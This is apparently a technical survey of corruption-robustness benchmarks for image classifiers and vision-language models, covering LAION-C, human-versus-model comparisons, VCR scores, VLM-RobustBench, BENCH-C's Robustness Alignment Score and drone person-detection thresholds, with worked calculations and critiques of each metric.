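To measure how far LAION-C is from web data, Li and colleagues had a CLIP network turn each picture into a list of features. They then compared collections of pictures by their Fréchet inception distance (FID),

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big),$$

where $\mu$ is the average feature list of a collection and $\Sigma$ describes how its features vary together. The distance from LAION is about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

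This supports their case, but FID also depends on what the pictures show and how strong the distortions are. Very heavy blur would raise it too, even though blur is common on the web. The FID for LAION-C's photographs before distortion would help show how much of the 70 comes from the distortions.

Li and colleagues also argue that if the same models do much worse on one test than on another, the harder test is probably less familiar. Difficulty is weak evidence of unfamiliarity here, because they made LAION-C hard on purpose. They picked distortions that models handled poorly in early trials, and set the highest intensity so that either people or a medium-sized vision transformer did no better than guessing. If models had done well on mosaics, the designers could have used smaller tiles.

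The LAION-C researchers ran a fine-tuning experiment to check that the distorted pictures were solvable at all, but it is more informative about the effect of familiarity with the distortions. They further trained a large vision transformer, ViT-H, on 336,000 other ImageNet photographs with the LAION-C distortions applied.

| Distortion | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | After, at the strongest setting |
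|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% | 47.7% |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2% | 93.6% | 90.0% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% | 93.4% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% | 92.5% |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% | 73.7% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% | 14.3% |

Fine-tuning raised the network's accuracy on Vertical Lines by 42 points, so the pictures contained the evidence and the network mostly lacked training in using it. On Stickers at the strongest setting, the network got only 14% right even after fine-tuning, which suggests that these pictures are hard mainly because little evidence is left. (The Stickers figures are approximate, since the paper's results by intensity imply an average of 61% after fine-tuning, not 67%.) Running the same experiment on ImageNet-C would complete the argument, since a much smaller gain there would suggest that web-trained models had already received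 this kind of training.

LAION-C separates models well. In the main results, 16 vision models score between 19% and 68%. Li and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 27 points among nine LAION-trained models, compared with an average of about 10 on older tests of unfamiliar data. The 27-point figure probably overstates how much the models differ, because the 16 overall scores have a standard deviation of 17 points, even though those models range from old ResNets to the largest transformers. The 27 points probably include differences between mild and strong distortions, because Li and colleagues evaluated the nine models at every intensity. Several of the older tests do not vary intensity.

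The two benchmarks also rank models somewhat differently. Across 40 models that score at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the Kendall rank correlation is 0.66, so about one in six pairs of models changes order.

A more practical objection is that a car camera will never produce some of these distortions, such as a mosaic of other photographs. Li and colleagues accept that the distortions are highly artificial, but argue that realistic corruptions are probably all in web data already, so only artificial ones can stand in for unexpected faults. They also connect the distortions to useful abilities, such as recognising a partly hidden object or adjusting to patchy light.

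The answer justifies using new distortions, but it doesn't establish that scores on these six predict how a model will handle a cracked lens or a failing sensor. Li and colleagues don't compare LAION-C scores with accuracy under real faults, and robustness to one corruption often doesn't carry over to another. LAION-C is best used as a supplement to tests of the faults a developer expects.

### People and models on LAION-C

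Nineteen students took the same test in a darkened laboratory. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Each gave 600 answers, for a total of 11,400. Each student saw only two of the six distortions, so every human score in the table is based on about six people. EVA-02 is a large vision transformer trained partly by filling in hidden parts of pictures.

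| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 93.6% |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 76.4% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 40.6% |
| Average | 47.0% | 55.2% | 66.8% |

EVA-02 beats the average person on all six distortions and the best person on four. EVA-G, from the same family, has a slightly higher average of 67.5%. GPT-4o (54.1%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (50.2%) score between the average person and the best person, and a ResNet-50 scores 19.9%.

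The 55.2% figure averages the best student result on each distortion, and no single student scored that on the whole benchmark. Each of those results comes from 300 answers and has a 95% margin of error of about five or six points, so EVA-02 and the best students are roughly level on Mosaic, Vertical Lines and Glitched. At the strongest Vertical Lines setting, people outperform every model. Nearly all of EVA-02's lead comes from the other three distortions, on which it averages 70% and the best students average 47%.

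The background may explain part of the models' lead. At the strongest settings, the shapes cover 93% of the object and the stickers 92%. Li and colleagues suspect that models identify the class from the remaining scenery, so a few patches of water would suggest a boat. This works when every picture contains one of 16 objects and the scenery gives a clue to which. It would be much less useful in a self-driving car, because a visible patch of road doesn't reveal whether a pedestrian is standing on it.

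The pattern of mistakes also suggests that models and people use different cues. Li and colleagues measure error consistency,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of pictures that a person and a model both get right or both get wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If each is right on 60% of the pictures, $p_e$ is $0.6^2+0.4^2=0.52$. Agreement on 70% would then give a $\kappa$ of about 0.38. The highest values in the study are around 0.4, although 1 would mean that both fail on exactly the same pictures.

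The results still mark a change from 2018, when Geirhos and colleagues found that people were more robust than three well-known networks to nearly all of the 12 kinds of degradation they tested. But how people compare with current models depends on the distortion, and an average over six artificial distortions doesn't show whether models now outperform people in ordinary fog or blur.

### A continuous scale of visible change

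Comparing people and models on ordinary corruptions requires a better scale than five fixed levels. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, point out that the same setting can have opposite effects on different pictures. Brightening can make an object easier to see in a dark photograph but wash it out in a bright one.

They therefore measure how much each picture visibly changes. Their measure is based on visual information fidelity (VIF), a formula that estimates how much of the original's visual information a person could still extract from the corrupted copy. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, use a simplified version,

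$$\Delta_v(x,x')=\max\big(0,\;1-\mathrm{VIF}(x,x')\big),$$

where $x$ is the original picture and $x'$ the corrupted copy. A value of 0 means no visible loss of quality and 1 means that all the visual information is gone. Visually-continuous corruption robustness (VCR) is the average accuracy over this whole scale:

$$\mathcal R_a=\mathbb E_{v\sim \mathrm{Uniform}(0,1)}\Big[\mathbb P\big(f(x')=f^*(x)\,\big|\,\Delta_v(x,x')=v\big)\Big].$$

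Here $f(x')$ is the model's answer and $f^*(x)$ the correct one. Shen and colleagues also calculate $\mathcal R_p$, which replaces the correct answer with the model's own answer to the clean picture, $f(x)$, so it measures consistency and needs no labels.

To estimate VCR for one corruption, 50,000 pictures are corrupted at randomly chosen strengths, and the visible change in each is measured. The pictures are then sorted into 40 bins by the amount of visible change, and a smooth curve that never rises is fitted to the model's accuracy in each bin. The score is the area under this curve.

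ImageNet-C covers much less of this scale, from 33% of it for motion blur and glass blur to 59% for brightness. Its Gaussian noise has almost no pictures with a visible change below 0.5, so even the mildest noise is usually quite damaging. This limited coverage can affect rankings. Two versions of NoisyMix, a data augmentation method, have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, but one has a higher VCR. Two networks trained on stylized pictures rank in one order by ImageNet-C accuracy and in the opposite order by VCR.

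For the human curves, Shen and colleagues recruited 7,718 people online and collected about 70,000 answers on corrupted pictures, covering 14 corruption types. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and people chose from 16 classes. Let $s^h$ be the human accuracy curve, $s^m$ the model's, and $A^h$ and $A^m$ the areas under them. Two indices compare the curves:

$$\mathrm{HMRI}=1-\frac{1}{A^h}\int_0^1\max\big(0,s^h-s^m\big)\,dv, \qquad \mathrm{MRSI}=\frac{1}{A^m}\int_0^1\max\big(0,s^m-s^h\big)\,dv.$$

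The human-relative model robustness index (HMRI) is 1 if the model is at least as accurate as people at every point on the scale. The model robustness superiority index (MRSI) is above 0 if the model is more accurate than people at one or more points.

Suppose that people are right 90% of the time up to a visible change of 0.8 and 40% of the time beyond it, while a model is right 80% and 50% of the time over the same two ranges. The area under the accuracy curve is 0.80 for people and 0.74 for the model. People lead by 0.1 over four fifths of the scale, so HMRI is $1-0.08/0.80=0.90$. The model leads by 0.1 over the remaining fifth, so MRSI is $0.02/0.74=0.03$. A simple difference between the two areas would hide the model's advantage on the most damaged pictures.

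None of the 21 networks that Shen and colleagues tested reached an HMRI of 1 for accuracy under Gaussian noise, though the best three beat people when the visible change exceeded 0.85. Across all 14 corruptions, the largest gaps between people and networks were for blur.

The published scores also allow an estimate of human accuracy, since HMRI times $A^h$ and $(1-\mathrm{MRSI})$ times $A^m$ both equal the area under both curves. For frost, a standard ResNet-50 averages 43% over the scale, with an HMRI of 0.52 and an MRSI of 0.01, so people must average about 81%. Further training on about 12,000 pictures corrupted across the whole scale raised the network's average to 58% and its HMRI to 0.69, but it had then already seen frost in training.

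Models do better on the consistency scores, and three networks reached an HMRI of 1 under Gaussian noise. However, nobody saw the same photograph twice, so the human score compares different people's answers. Ordinary disagreement between people therefore lowers it, whereas a network always gives the same answer to an unchanged picture. This probably explains why every network is more consistent than people when the noise is slight.

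The choice of corruptions is a likely reason why Shen and colleagues' accuracy results differ from those on LAION-C. The models' lead on LAION-C comes from covered objects and uneven brightness, while Shen and colleagues tested mostly blur, noise and colour changes. The two studies also tested different models. Viewing time doesn't explain the difference, because Li and colleagues' students had over ten times as long to look, which should have helped people rather than models.

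VCR can't cover every corruption because VIF does not work for geometric changes, such as rotation. Its score also weights every degree of visible change equally, although Shen and colleagues note that evaluators can use other weights, for example to emphasise heavy snow for a system in the Arctic.

### Severity measured by human accuracy

Equal visible change doesn't guarantee equal difficulty either. In Shen and colleagues' data, human accuracy starts to fall steeply at different points on the scale for different corruptions. The human accuracy curves are similar among the four kinds of noise and among five kinds of blur, but frost, brightness and motion blur each have a distinct curve.

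Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, measure severity directly by how much a distortion lowers human accuracy. They object to mCE's use of AlexNet because it replaces one arbitrary scale with another. Their score for a distorted set of pictures is

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar l_d-\bar l_{ud}}{s_{ud}},$$

where $\bar l_d$ and $\bar l_{ud}$ are the average logits of people's accuracy on distorted and undistorted pictures, and $s_{ud}$ is the standard deviation of the undistorted logits. If accuracy falls from 95% to 80%, for example, the logit falls from 2.94 to 1.39. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the score is about −3.1.

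This method was applied to an existing set of human answers covering 65 combinations of distortion and strength. Some settings that look nothing alike were about equally hard for people, such as one that removes fine detail and one that leaves only fine detail. The data include only four people per combination, so the positions on the scale are approximate.

Grouping pictures by difficulty changed which models made the most human-like mistakes. The mistakes of convolutional networks such as ResNets were more like people's than those of vision transformers under moderate distortion, but less like people's under strong distortion.

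### When a corruption destroys the evidence

In 11 of the 65 combinations, people did no better than chance. Xu and colleagues leave these out when comparing models with people, because the pictures seem to contain little or nothing to recognise. Such pictures also affect robustness scores, because an error on a picture with no evidence left is not a failure of robustness.

Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, call a change to an image safe if the correct label stays the same and unsafe if the correct label changes. For example, turning a photograph of a dog into one of a cat is unsafe, and a model that still answers "dog" is wrong. They treat all 150 combinations of corruption type and severity from ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar as safe, but observe that weather and digital corruptions at severity level 5 tend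 to "remove most of the signal", and that weather corruptions are harder than noise at the same level.

Heavy fog therefore fits neither category neatly. The label "pedestrian" stays correct, but the image may no longer contain the evidence for it. An evaluator who checks only that the label is still correct would count the resulting error against the model.

Such pictures put a ceiling on the score. If a share $u$ of the test pictures contains no evidence and there are $K$ equally common classes, the best expected accuracy is

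$$(1-u)+\frac{u}{K}.$$

With 16 classes and 40% of the pictures destroyed, the accuracy ceiling is 62.5%. A model that scores 60% would be close to the best possible, even though its drop in accuracy might look severe.

$u$ is difficult to determine. If people recognise the object, the picture must contain enough evidence to identify it, but people can also miss evidence that is there. On Luminance Checkerboard, the best person got 63% of the pictures right and the best model 99%. Fine-tuning a model can reveal evidence that people miss, as it did for the strongest Vertical Lines corruption. If the model fails to learn, that is weaker evidence that the information is missing, because a different network might succeed.

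Human accuracy is therefore better as a minimum requirement than as a ceiling. Hu and colleagues use it this way. They tested about 2,000 people on pictures of cars under eight kinds of change and estimated how much visible change people tolerate before their accuracy suffers. The limit for frost is 0.84. They require a model to be at least as accurate on pictures within the limit as on the originals, and they don't count errors beyond it as violations.

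Evaluators should still test beyond the limit, but report those results separately. A hidden pedestrian is in just as much danger whether or not a better classifier could have found them. Beyond the limit, the car needs to recognise that its cameras can't see. NHTSA raised this problem with Tesla, and classification accuracy doesn't measure that ability.

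## Vision-language models: what an average can hide

A vision-language model answers a written question about a picture instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. Its vision encoder turns the picture into numbers. Another part converts these into the form that a language model uses for text, and the language model processes them together with the question. Most benchmarks use multiple-choice questions so that a program can check the answers.

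A vision-language model can sometimes answer correctly without using the picture. Asked the colour of ripe bananas in a photograph, it can reasonably answer "yellow" even when fog hides them. A drop in accuracy is therefore ambiguous. In *UMM-JEPA* (2026), blanking out half of each picture's patches lowered a new model's accuracy by 7.3 points and Qwen-VL's by only 2.3. The new model may be less robust, or it may make more use of the picture, so *UMM-JEPA* does not present this as a robustness result.

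*VLM-RobustBench* measures how much a model uses pictures by asking the same questions with no picture at all. If $A_{\text{clean}}$ is accuracy with the clean picture and $A_{\varnothing}$ accuracy without one, the visual gain is

$$\mathrm{VG}=A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\varnothing}.$$

Dividing the accuracy drop in one corrupted setting, $\Delta_c$, by the visual gain gives a normalised error, $\Delta_c/\mathrm{VG}$. At 100%, the model is no more accurate with the corrupted picture than with no picture. The paper calls this "relative corruption error", but the ImageNet-C measure of the same name divides by AlexNet's results instead.

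### Rare failures behind a small average

*VLM-RobustBench* covers 11 open-weight models. Nine answer directly, and two are versions that reason at length first. Of the 49 corruption types, 42 have three severities and seven are either on or off, which makes 133 settings. It samples 20% of two existing question sets, taking 869 questions from MMBench, which depend heavily on what the picture shows, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which are exam questions with ten options each.

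To find failures that an average would hide, the benchmark reports the worst-case drop over all 133 settings and a severe-failure rate:

$$\text{severe-failure rate}=\frac{\text{number of settings with } \Delta_c>0.1\,A_{\text{clean}}}{133}.$$

The table shows four of the nine direct-answer models on MMBench. The mean drop is the average normalised error multiplied by the visual gain.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Mean drop | Worst-case drop | Severe failures |
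|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7% | 1.7 points | 29.4 points | 5 of 133 |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4% | 2.1 points | 33.9 points | 6 of 133 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85.3% | 2.8 points | 32.1 points | 11 of 133 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3% | 3.5 points | 30.5 points | 13 of 133 |

Qwen3-VL-30B has a normalised error of 3.5% and a visual gain of 47.7 points, so its mean drop is about 1.7 points. In 39 settings it does slightly better than on clean pictures. But the drop is 29.4 points under strong upsampling, which enlarges the picture, and 23.2 points under strong elastic distortion. These two settings, together with strong zoom blur and medium upsampling, account for about a third of its total loss. The mean drop would be almost irrelevant to a website that enlarged every uploaded picture in this way.

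The largest drop across 133 settings is biased upwards, but chance can't explain a drop this large, and strong upsampling is the worst setting for all nine models. The reason is less clear. Enlarging a picture removes nothing from it, so the harm must come from the interpolated pixels or from a later step. The benchmark's developers suspect that interpolation disrupts the patches that the vision encoder divides a picture into. But if the program also crops the enlarged picture back to its original size, most of the scene is lost, and the result is weak evidence about interpolation.

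Some of the on-off changes can also alter the correct answer. Inverting the colours can do this when a question is about colour, and mirroring swaps left and right. On MMBench, inverting the colours lowers the score by an average of 10.1 points, turning the picture upside down by 10.3 and mirroring it by 6.9. The paper treats these drops as failures on trivial changes, but some of the "wrong" answers may describe the altered picture correctly.

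Averaging over models also hides differences between them. Strong shot noise lowers Gemma's MMBench score by 12.9 points and the Qwen models' by 5.1. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), which tests seven models that control robots, retention averages 33% when something blocks the view, but ranges from 23% to 44% across models.

### Severity levels that do not track difficulty

Glass blur at its mildest setting lowers the nine direct-answer models' MMBench scores by an average of 8.1 points. Strong darkening, which leaves a picture with a tenth of its brightness, lowers them by 1.6. Glass blur does less harm as its severity increases, so testing only the strongest settings would miss much of its effect. The Qwen models lose 7.0 points at low severity, 5.6 at medium and 4.1 at high, and the InternVL models lose 9.8, 8.3 and 7.1.

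The benchmark's settings may explain this. Glass blur scrambles neighbouring pixels and also smooths the picture, but only the width of the smoothing is listed as changing between levels. More smoothing may partly repair the scrambling. If so, the levels are ordered correctly by amount of blur but not by total damage.

For each model and corruption type, the benchmark's developers also checked whether the drop ever shrank as severity rose. It did in 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. They argue that this is real model behaviour, not sampling error, because the corruptions use fixed random seeds. Fixed seeds make the test repeatable, but the choice of questions is still partly a matter of chance. If a corruption is harmless at all three severity levels, the three measured drops come out in random order. Only one of the six possible orders is increasing, so, ignoring ties, the drop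 would shrink at some point five times out of six. On MMMU-Pro, half of the results at the highest severity are drops of one point or less, so chance could account for much of the 56%.

The mismatch also appears on GQA, a set of questions about pictures. *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026) reports that accuracy rises from 56.8% to 58.6% to 60.5% as overexposure gets stronger.

Severity can be set by the model's own drop in score instead of by human accuracy. For each model and corruption, *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026) picks the lowest of four strengths that lowers the model's score by at least 15 points on 200 trial questions. On the full question sets, 47 of the 57 combinations still met the target after allowing for sampling error. This procedure suits the study of repair methods because it gives every model similar damage to start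 with. For the same reason, the drops can't be used to rank models, but an evaluator could instead compare how strong a corruption each model tolerates before it loses 15 points.

### When the visual gain is small

The average visual gain is 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, where models can often answer correctly without the image. Dividing by such a small gain can make ordinary results look extreme. Gemma-3-12B loses almost the same number of points on both benchmarks.

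| Gemma-3-12B | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 85.3% | 33.0% |
| Accuracy without the picture | 41.2% | 22.2% |
| Visual gain | 44.1 points | 10.8 points |
| Mean drop | 2.8 points | 2.6 points |
| Mean normalised error | 6.4% | 24.2% |
| Drop that counts as severe | over 8.5 points | over 3.3 points |
| Severe-failure rate | 8.3% | 27.1% |
| Worst-case drop | 32.1 points | 9.9 points |

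The normalised error is almost four times as high on MMMU-Pro. It fairly describes how much of the picture's benefit the model loses, but it will badly mislead a user who reads it as a rate of extra mistakes. The severe-failure rate can mislead in a similar way, because its threshold is a drop of a tenth of clean accuracy. Gemma fails "severely" three times as often on MMMU-Pro mainly because a much smaller drop counts as severe there.

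Qwen3-VL-4B is a more extreme case. On MMMU-Pro its visual gain is 7.1 points and its mean normalised error is −6.8%, so it does better on corrupted pictures than on clean ones. In accuracy, this is

$$0.068\times 7.1 = 0.48 \text{ points},$$

or two to three of the 532 questions. It may be even fewer. The published MMMU-Pro accuracies all match whole numbers of correct answers out of 324, and this model's 31.5% is impossible with 532, so the scores probably come from 324 questions. Half a point is then one or two.

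The model beats its clean accuracy in 99 of the 133 settings, but this doesn't rule out chance, because all 99 comparisons use the same clean result. If the model got two of the clean questions wrong by chance, most harmless corruptions will appear to improve its accuracy.

Strong upsampling and strong elastic distortion give the same model normalised errors above 100%. The paper calls these corruptions "truly adversarial" because the model does worse with the corrupted picture than with none. The drop is 7.4 points and the visual gain is 7.1, a difference of one answer out of 324 questions.

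The visual gain has its own margin of error. Suppose that removing the picture changes whether the model is right on 30% of the questions, in either direction. With a visual gain of 7.1 points, the 95% margin is almost five points for 532 questions and about six for 324, so the true gain could easily be half or nearly double the measured value. It is safer to publish the clean, corrupted and no-picture accuracies side by side than to divide by the gain, and readers who want the ratio can calculate it from those figures.

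*BRUCE* lists both average and maximum degradation, which is a good way to keep rare failures visible. But one of its models, Claude Opus 4.7, has a clean accuracy of zero on a set of multiple-choice chemistry questions, so retention, which is a ratio to clean accuracy, is undefined there. The paper attributes the zero to difficult questions. Guessing would normally get some right, so a problem in reading the model's answers seems at least as likely.

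A low visual gain can also make a weak model look robust, because its score has little room to fall. The direct-answer version of Qwen3-VL-8B gets 35.2% of MMMU-Pro right and drops by about 0.5 points on average when the pictures are corrupted. The version that reasons first gets 50.0% right and drops by 3.8, but is still far more accurate on the average corrupted picture. Under strong upsampling, however, it falls to 26.9%, about the same as the direct version's 26.3%.

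### Gains and losses that cancel

Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly when the pictures are clean. When fog is added, it gets eight of those 50 wrong but answers nine others correctly. Its accuracy rises from 50% to 51%, although someone who relied on it for the original 50 questions would now get eight wrong answers.

If $L$ is the share of questions that go from right to wrong and $G$ the share that go from wrong to right, the accuracy drop is

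$$\Delta = L-G.$$

On MMMU-Pro, low-severity corruption lowers accuracy by an average of 0.4 points, but models lose 2.2 correct answers per hundred questions and gain 1.7. The changes are more one-sided under strong corruption on MMBench, where models lose 6.3 and gain 1.8. Qwen3-VL-4B appears to improve on MMMU-Pro, but it loses 2.4 correct answers per hundred while gaining about 2.8.

These shares help check a paper's numbers, because a drop can never exceed $L$. One table in *VLM-RobustBench* gives the Qwen models an average drop of 4.0 points under strong darkening, but another shows them losing only about 3.1 correct answers per hundred, so one of the two must be wrong.

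Corruption can produce gains without improving the model's understanding. If a corruption made a model guess at random among four options, the model would get about a quarter of its earlier wrong answers right. A weak model has many wrong answers that could become right and few right ones to lose, so its accuracy can rise by luck.

Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*, prefer a different explanation for such rises. They tested three small models under noise, two kinds of blur, snow and fog. On MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, the older model LLaVA-v1.5-7B answered 23.3% of the questions correctly with clean pictures and 24.1% to 24.8% with degraded ones, depending on the kind of degradation. They found that degradation concentrates the model's attention on fewer parts of the picture, and suggest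 that this may help it reason.

That may happen, but the accuracy gains are weak evidence for it. All five gains are measured against the same clean score, so a slightly unlucky clean run would produce all of them. The strongest of the three models, Qwen-2.5-VL-3B, gained nothing on MathVista and lost about four to nine points under every corruption except fog. All three models lost accuracy on questions that require reading text in the picture. LLaVA-v1.6, for example, fell from 63.8% to 51.5% under defocus blur, while its accuracy on a set of science questions rose slightly. An average over several question sets could hide that difference.

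Very small changes can also alter answers. Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, made 15 slightly brighter or darker copies of each picture in a set of physics questions. The answer changed on 9.6% of questions for GPT-5.5, 21.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, 47.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 62.4% for Gemma-3-12B. These rates appear to count a question if any of its copies changes the answer, so the chance of a change on a single copy is lower. Commercial models can also give different answers to the same question from run to run. Asking about the unchanged picture 15 times would show how much of the effect comes from that variation.

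Jung and colleagues score models on whether they keep their original answer, right or wrong, so the score measures consistency rather than correctness. The two open models were right on only about 30% of the pictures that changed their answers, so most of those changes mattered for accuracy.

### BENCH-C and the Robustness Alignment Score

Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, built BENCH-C, a test set of 849 multiple-choice questions for studying such changes. They tested 13 models on each question under 19 corruption types at five severities. These are the average results over all models and corruptions.

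| Clean picture | Corrupted picture | Share of results |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 39.9% |
| Right | Wrong | 12.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 4.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 43.2% |

Accuracy falls from 52.0% to 44.7%. This 7.2-point drop understates the damage to originally correct answers, 23% of which become wrong. According to the paper's abstract, mild corruptions can also improve accuracy. But the paper's tables average over severities, and in those averages all 13 models lose between 4.0 and 11.5 points.

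A model can also keep its answer but become less sure of it. To measure this, Sui and colleagues convert a model's raw scores for the options into probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$ that add up to 1. They then calculate two quantities, with the clean picture and again with the corrupted one:

$$S=\frac{-\sum_{k}p_k\log p_k}{\log K}, \qquad C=\big|\,\mathbf 1\{\text{the answer is right}\}-\max_k p_k\,\big|.$$

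$S$ is the uncertainty. It is 0 if one option has all the probability and 1 if all options are equally likely. $C$ is the mismatch between confidence and correctness, so it is low for a confident right answer and high for a confident wrong one. Let $\Delta S$ and $\Delta C$ be the changes from the clean picture to the corrupted one, and let $[x]_+$ mean $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The Robustness Alignment Score (RAS) is

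$$\mathrm{RAS}=-\Delta C-[\Delta C]_+[-\Delta S]_+-[\Delta S]_+[-\Delta C]_+ .$$

The first term rewards a better match between confidence and correctness. The second adds an extra penalty if the match gets worse while the model becomes more certain, and the third reduces the reward if the match improves but the model becomes less certain. The score runs from −2 to 1, and 0 means no change.

Suppose a question has four options and the model answers it correctly on the clean picture with 70% confidence. Here are four possible results after corruption, with the remaining probability split equally among the other options.

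| Answer after corruption | Confidence | Effect on accuracy | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 70% | None | 0 |
| Right | 40% | None | −0.30 |
| Wrong | 40% | One answer lost | −0.10 |
| Wrong | 90% | One answer lost | −0.82 |

The second row shows what RAS adds, because accuracy would miss the loss of confidence. The last row shows the heavy penalty for a confident mistake. But the third row scores better than the second, even though the model no longer gives the correct answer. This happens whenever confidence is below 50%, because a wrong answer then matches the model's confidence better than a right answer given with the same confidence. This is a serious weakness in a robustness score, so RAS should always be reported with accuracy.

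In practice, RAS mostly follows the accuracy drop. RAS averages −0.080 over the 13 models. Lost answers contribute −0.085 and gained answers +0.022. Answers that stay right or stay wrong are much more numerous but contribute only −0.017. No model's rank by RAS is more than two places from its rank by accuracy drop.

The RAS ranking differs more from the ranking by corrupted accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL has the best corrupted accuracy, 55.2%, and the worst RAS. Emu3-Chat has the second-best RAS but gets only 31.1% of corrupted questions right. Sui and colleagues interpret Qwen2.5-VL's result as silent damage. But Qwen2.5-VL also has the largest accuracy drop, and someone choosing a model to answer questions about blurred pictures should still prefer it.

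Comparing RAS between models is also risky. Doubling all of a model's raw scores before converting them into probabilities would change its confidence, and therefore its RAS, without changing its answers. Sui and colleagues say the probabilities are meant for comparisons within one model, but they also rank the 13 models by RAS. RAS is better suited to finding which corruptions make a particular model hesitant or overconfident.

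### The cost of choosing sensitive questions

BENCH-C makes these changes easier to see by leaving out questions that corruption hardly affects. Sui and colleagues started with 4,000 questions from six existing benchmarks and gave them to three small models, none of which is among the 13 they tested later. For each question and corruption type, they recorded a model's answers at the five severities and calculated how much those answers varied:

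$$G=\frac{K}{K-1}\Big(1-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k^2\Big),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of the five answers that chose option $k$. With four options, the answers A, A, A, B, B give $G=0.64$, and five identical answers give 0. The formula leaves out the answer to the clean picture, so a question that a model gets right when clean and wrong in the same way at every severity also scores 0. The selection can therefore miss some of the most consistent failures.

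All three models varied their answers on 1,750 of the questions. Sui and colleagues added a score for how much each question and picture differed from those already chosen, and kept the 849 questions with above-average totals.

The resulting test is sensitive, but it does not estimate how well models do on ordinary questions. If models lost no accuracy on the rejected questions, the average drop over the original 4,000 would be only $0.212\times7.2$, or about 1.5 points. The selection also made maps, charts and web pages more common and driving scenes less common, so a carmaker would learn less from BENCH-C than from a random sample of the same pool. Sui and colleagues say that the test does not measure how often failures occur naturally.

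The choice of models also affects which questions are selected. When Sui and colleagues repeated the selection without one of the three models, between 641 and 690 of the 849 questions remained. For text questions, *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) warns that choosing questions to defeat one model can make a test unduly hard for similar models. Filtering questions with one model may also not work for others. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) removed legal exam questions that one model could answer from the options alone. That model then scored 20% on the remaining questions, below chance, but GPT-5.6 still scored 52%.

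The 13 tested models do vary their answers on BENCH-C's questions, which is some reassurance. A stronger check would also test them on the rejected questions. A random sample of a few hundred would be enough to estimate the drop over the whole pool, as

$$\Delta_{\text{pool}}=0.212\,\Delta_{\text{selected}}+0.788\,\Delta_{\text{rejected}}.$$

For example, if the rejected questions lost an average of one point, the drop over the pool would be about 2.3 points. Developers could then use the selected questions to study how a model fails and the weighted figure to estimate how often it fails.

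## Reporting corruption results with clean accuracy: detectors, sensors and a worked example

A rescue team choosing a drone needs different numbers from a researcher comparing training methods. Three benchmarks from 2026, one for drone cameras and two for industrial sensors, show what to report for a particular use. A one-page report on ResNet-50 involves the same choices.

### A detection threshold fixed in advance

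Emergency agencies fly drones over open country and run software on the footage to find missing people. Developers usually test this software on pictures taken in calm, clear daylight, but many missions take place after floods, in smoke or at night. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) therefore tested three detectors under nine simulated conditions at three severities, using two sets of aerial photographs. SARD has 862 test pictures showing 1,097 people from fairly low altitude, and HERIDAL has 101 pictures showing 337 people from high up.

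A detector draws a box around each possible person and gives the box a confidence score. The operator sees only the boxes that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall, the share of people the detector finds, but usually lowers precision, the share of boxes that really contain a person. For each detector and dataset, Vinaykumar and Kamasani chose the threshold with the best balance of the two on clean validation pictures and kept it for every corrupted condition.

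Retuning the threshold for each condition would overstate how well a detector works in a real search, because it requires knowing where the people are in the corrupted pictures, and a rescue team doesn't know that. The benchmark's average precision scores give a rough idea of how large the effect could be. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies. Precision can't exceed 1, so average precision can't exceed the highest recall the detector reaches at any threshold. In the mildest low-light condition on SARD, the detector RT-DETR has a recall of 26.0% at its fixed threshold and an average precision of 0.421. By lowering the threshold, a vendor could therefore report a recall of at least 42% for the same detector, though possibly with many false alarms.

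A fixed threshold can also make a failure look worse than it is, if the detector still finds people but scores them just below the threshold. Average precision helps distinguish this case from one where the detector misses people altogether, which is why Vinaykumar and Kamasani report it alongside recall. A team could legitimately use a lower threshold at dusk, provided it chose that threshold beforehand on dark validation pictures and the drone measures the light in flight. The evaluator should then test the detector with that rule in place.

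The table gives the recall of one detector, YOLOv11, at the highest severity.

| Condition | SARD | HERIDAL |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 89.1% | 76.9% |
| Rain | 85.5% | 5.6% |
| Glare from water | 66.6% | 65.3% |
| Standing water | 49.5% | 39.8% |
| Motion blur | 47.8% | 0.3% |
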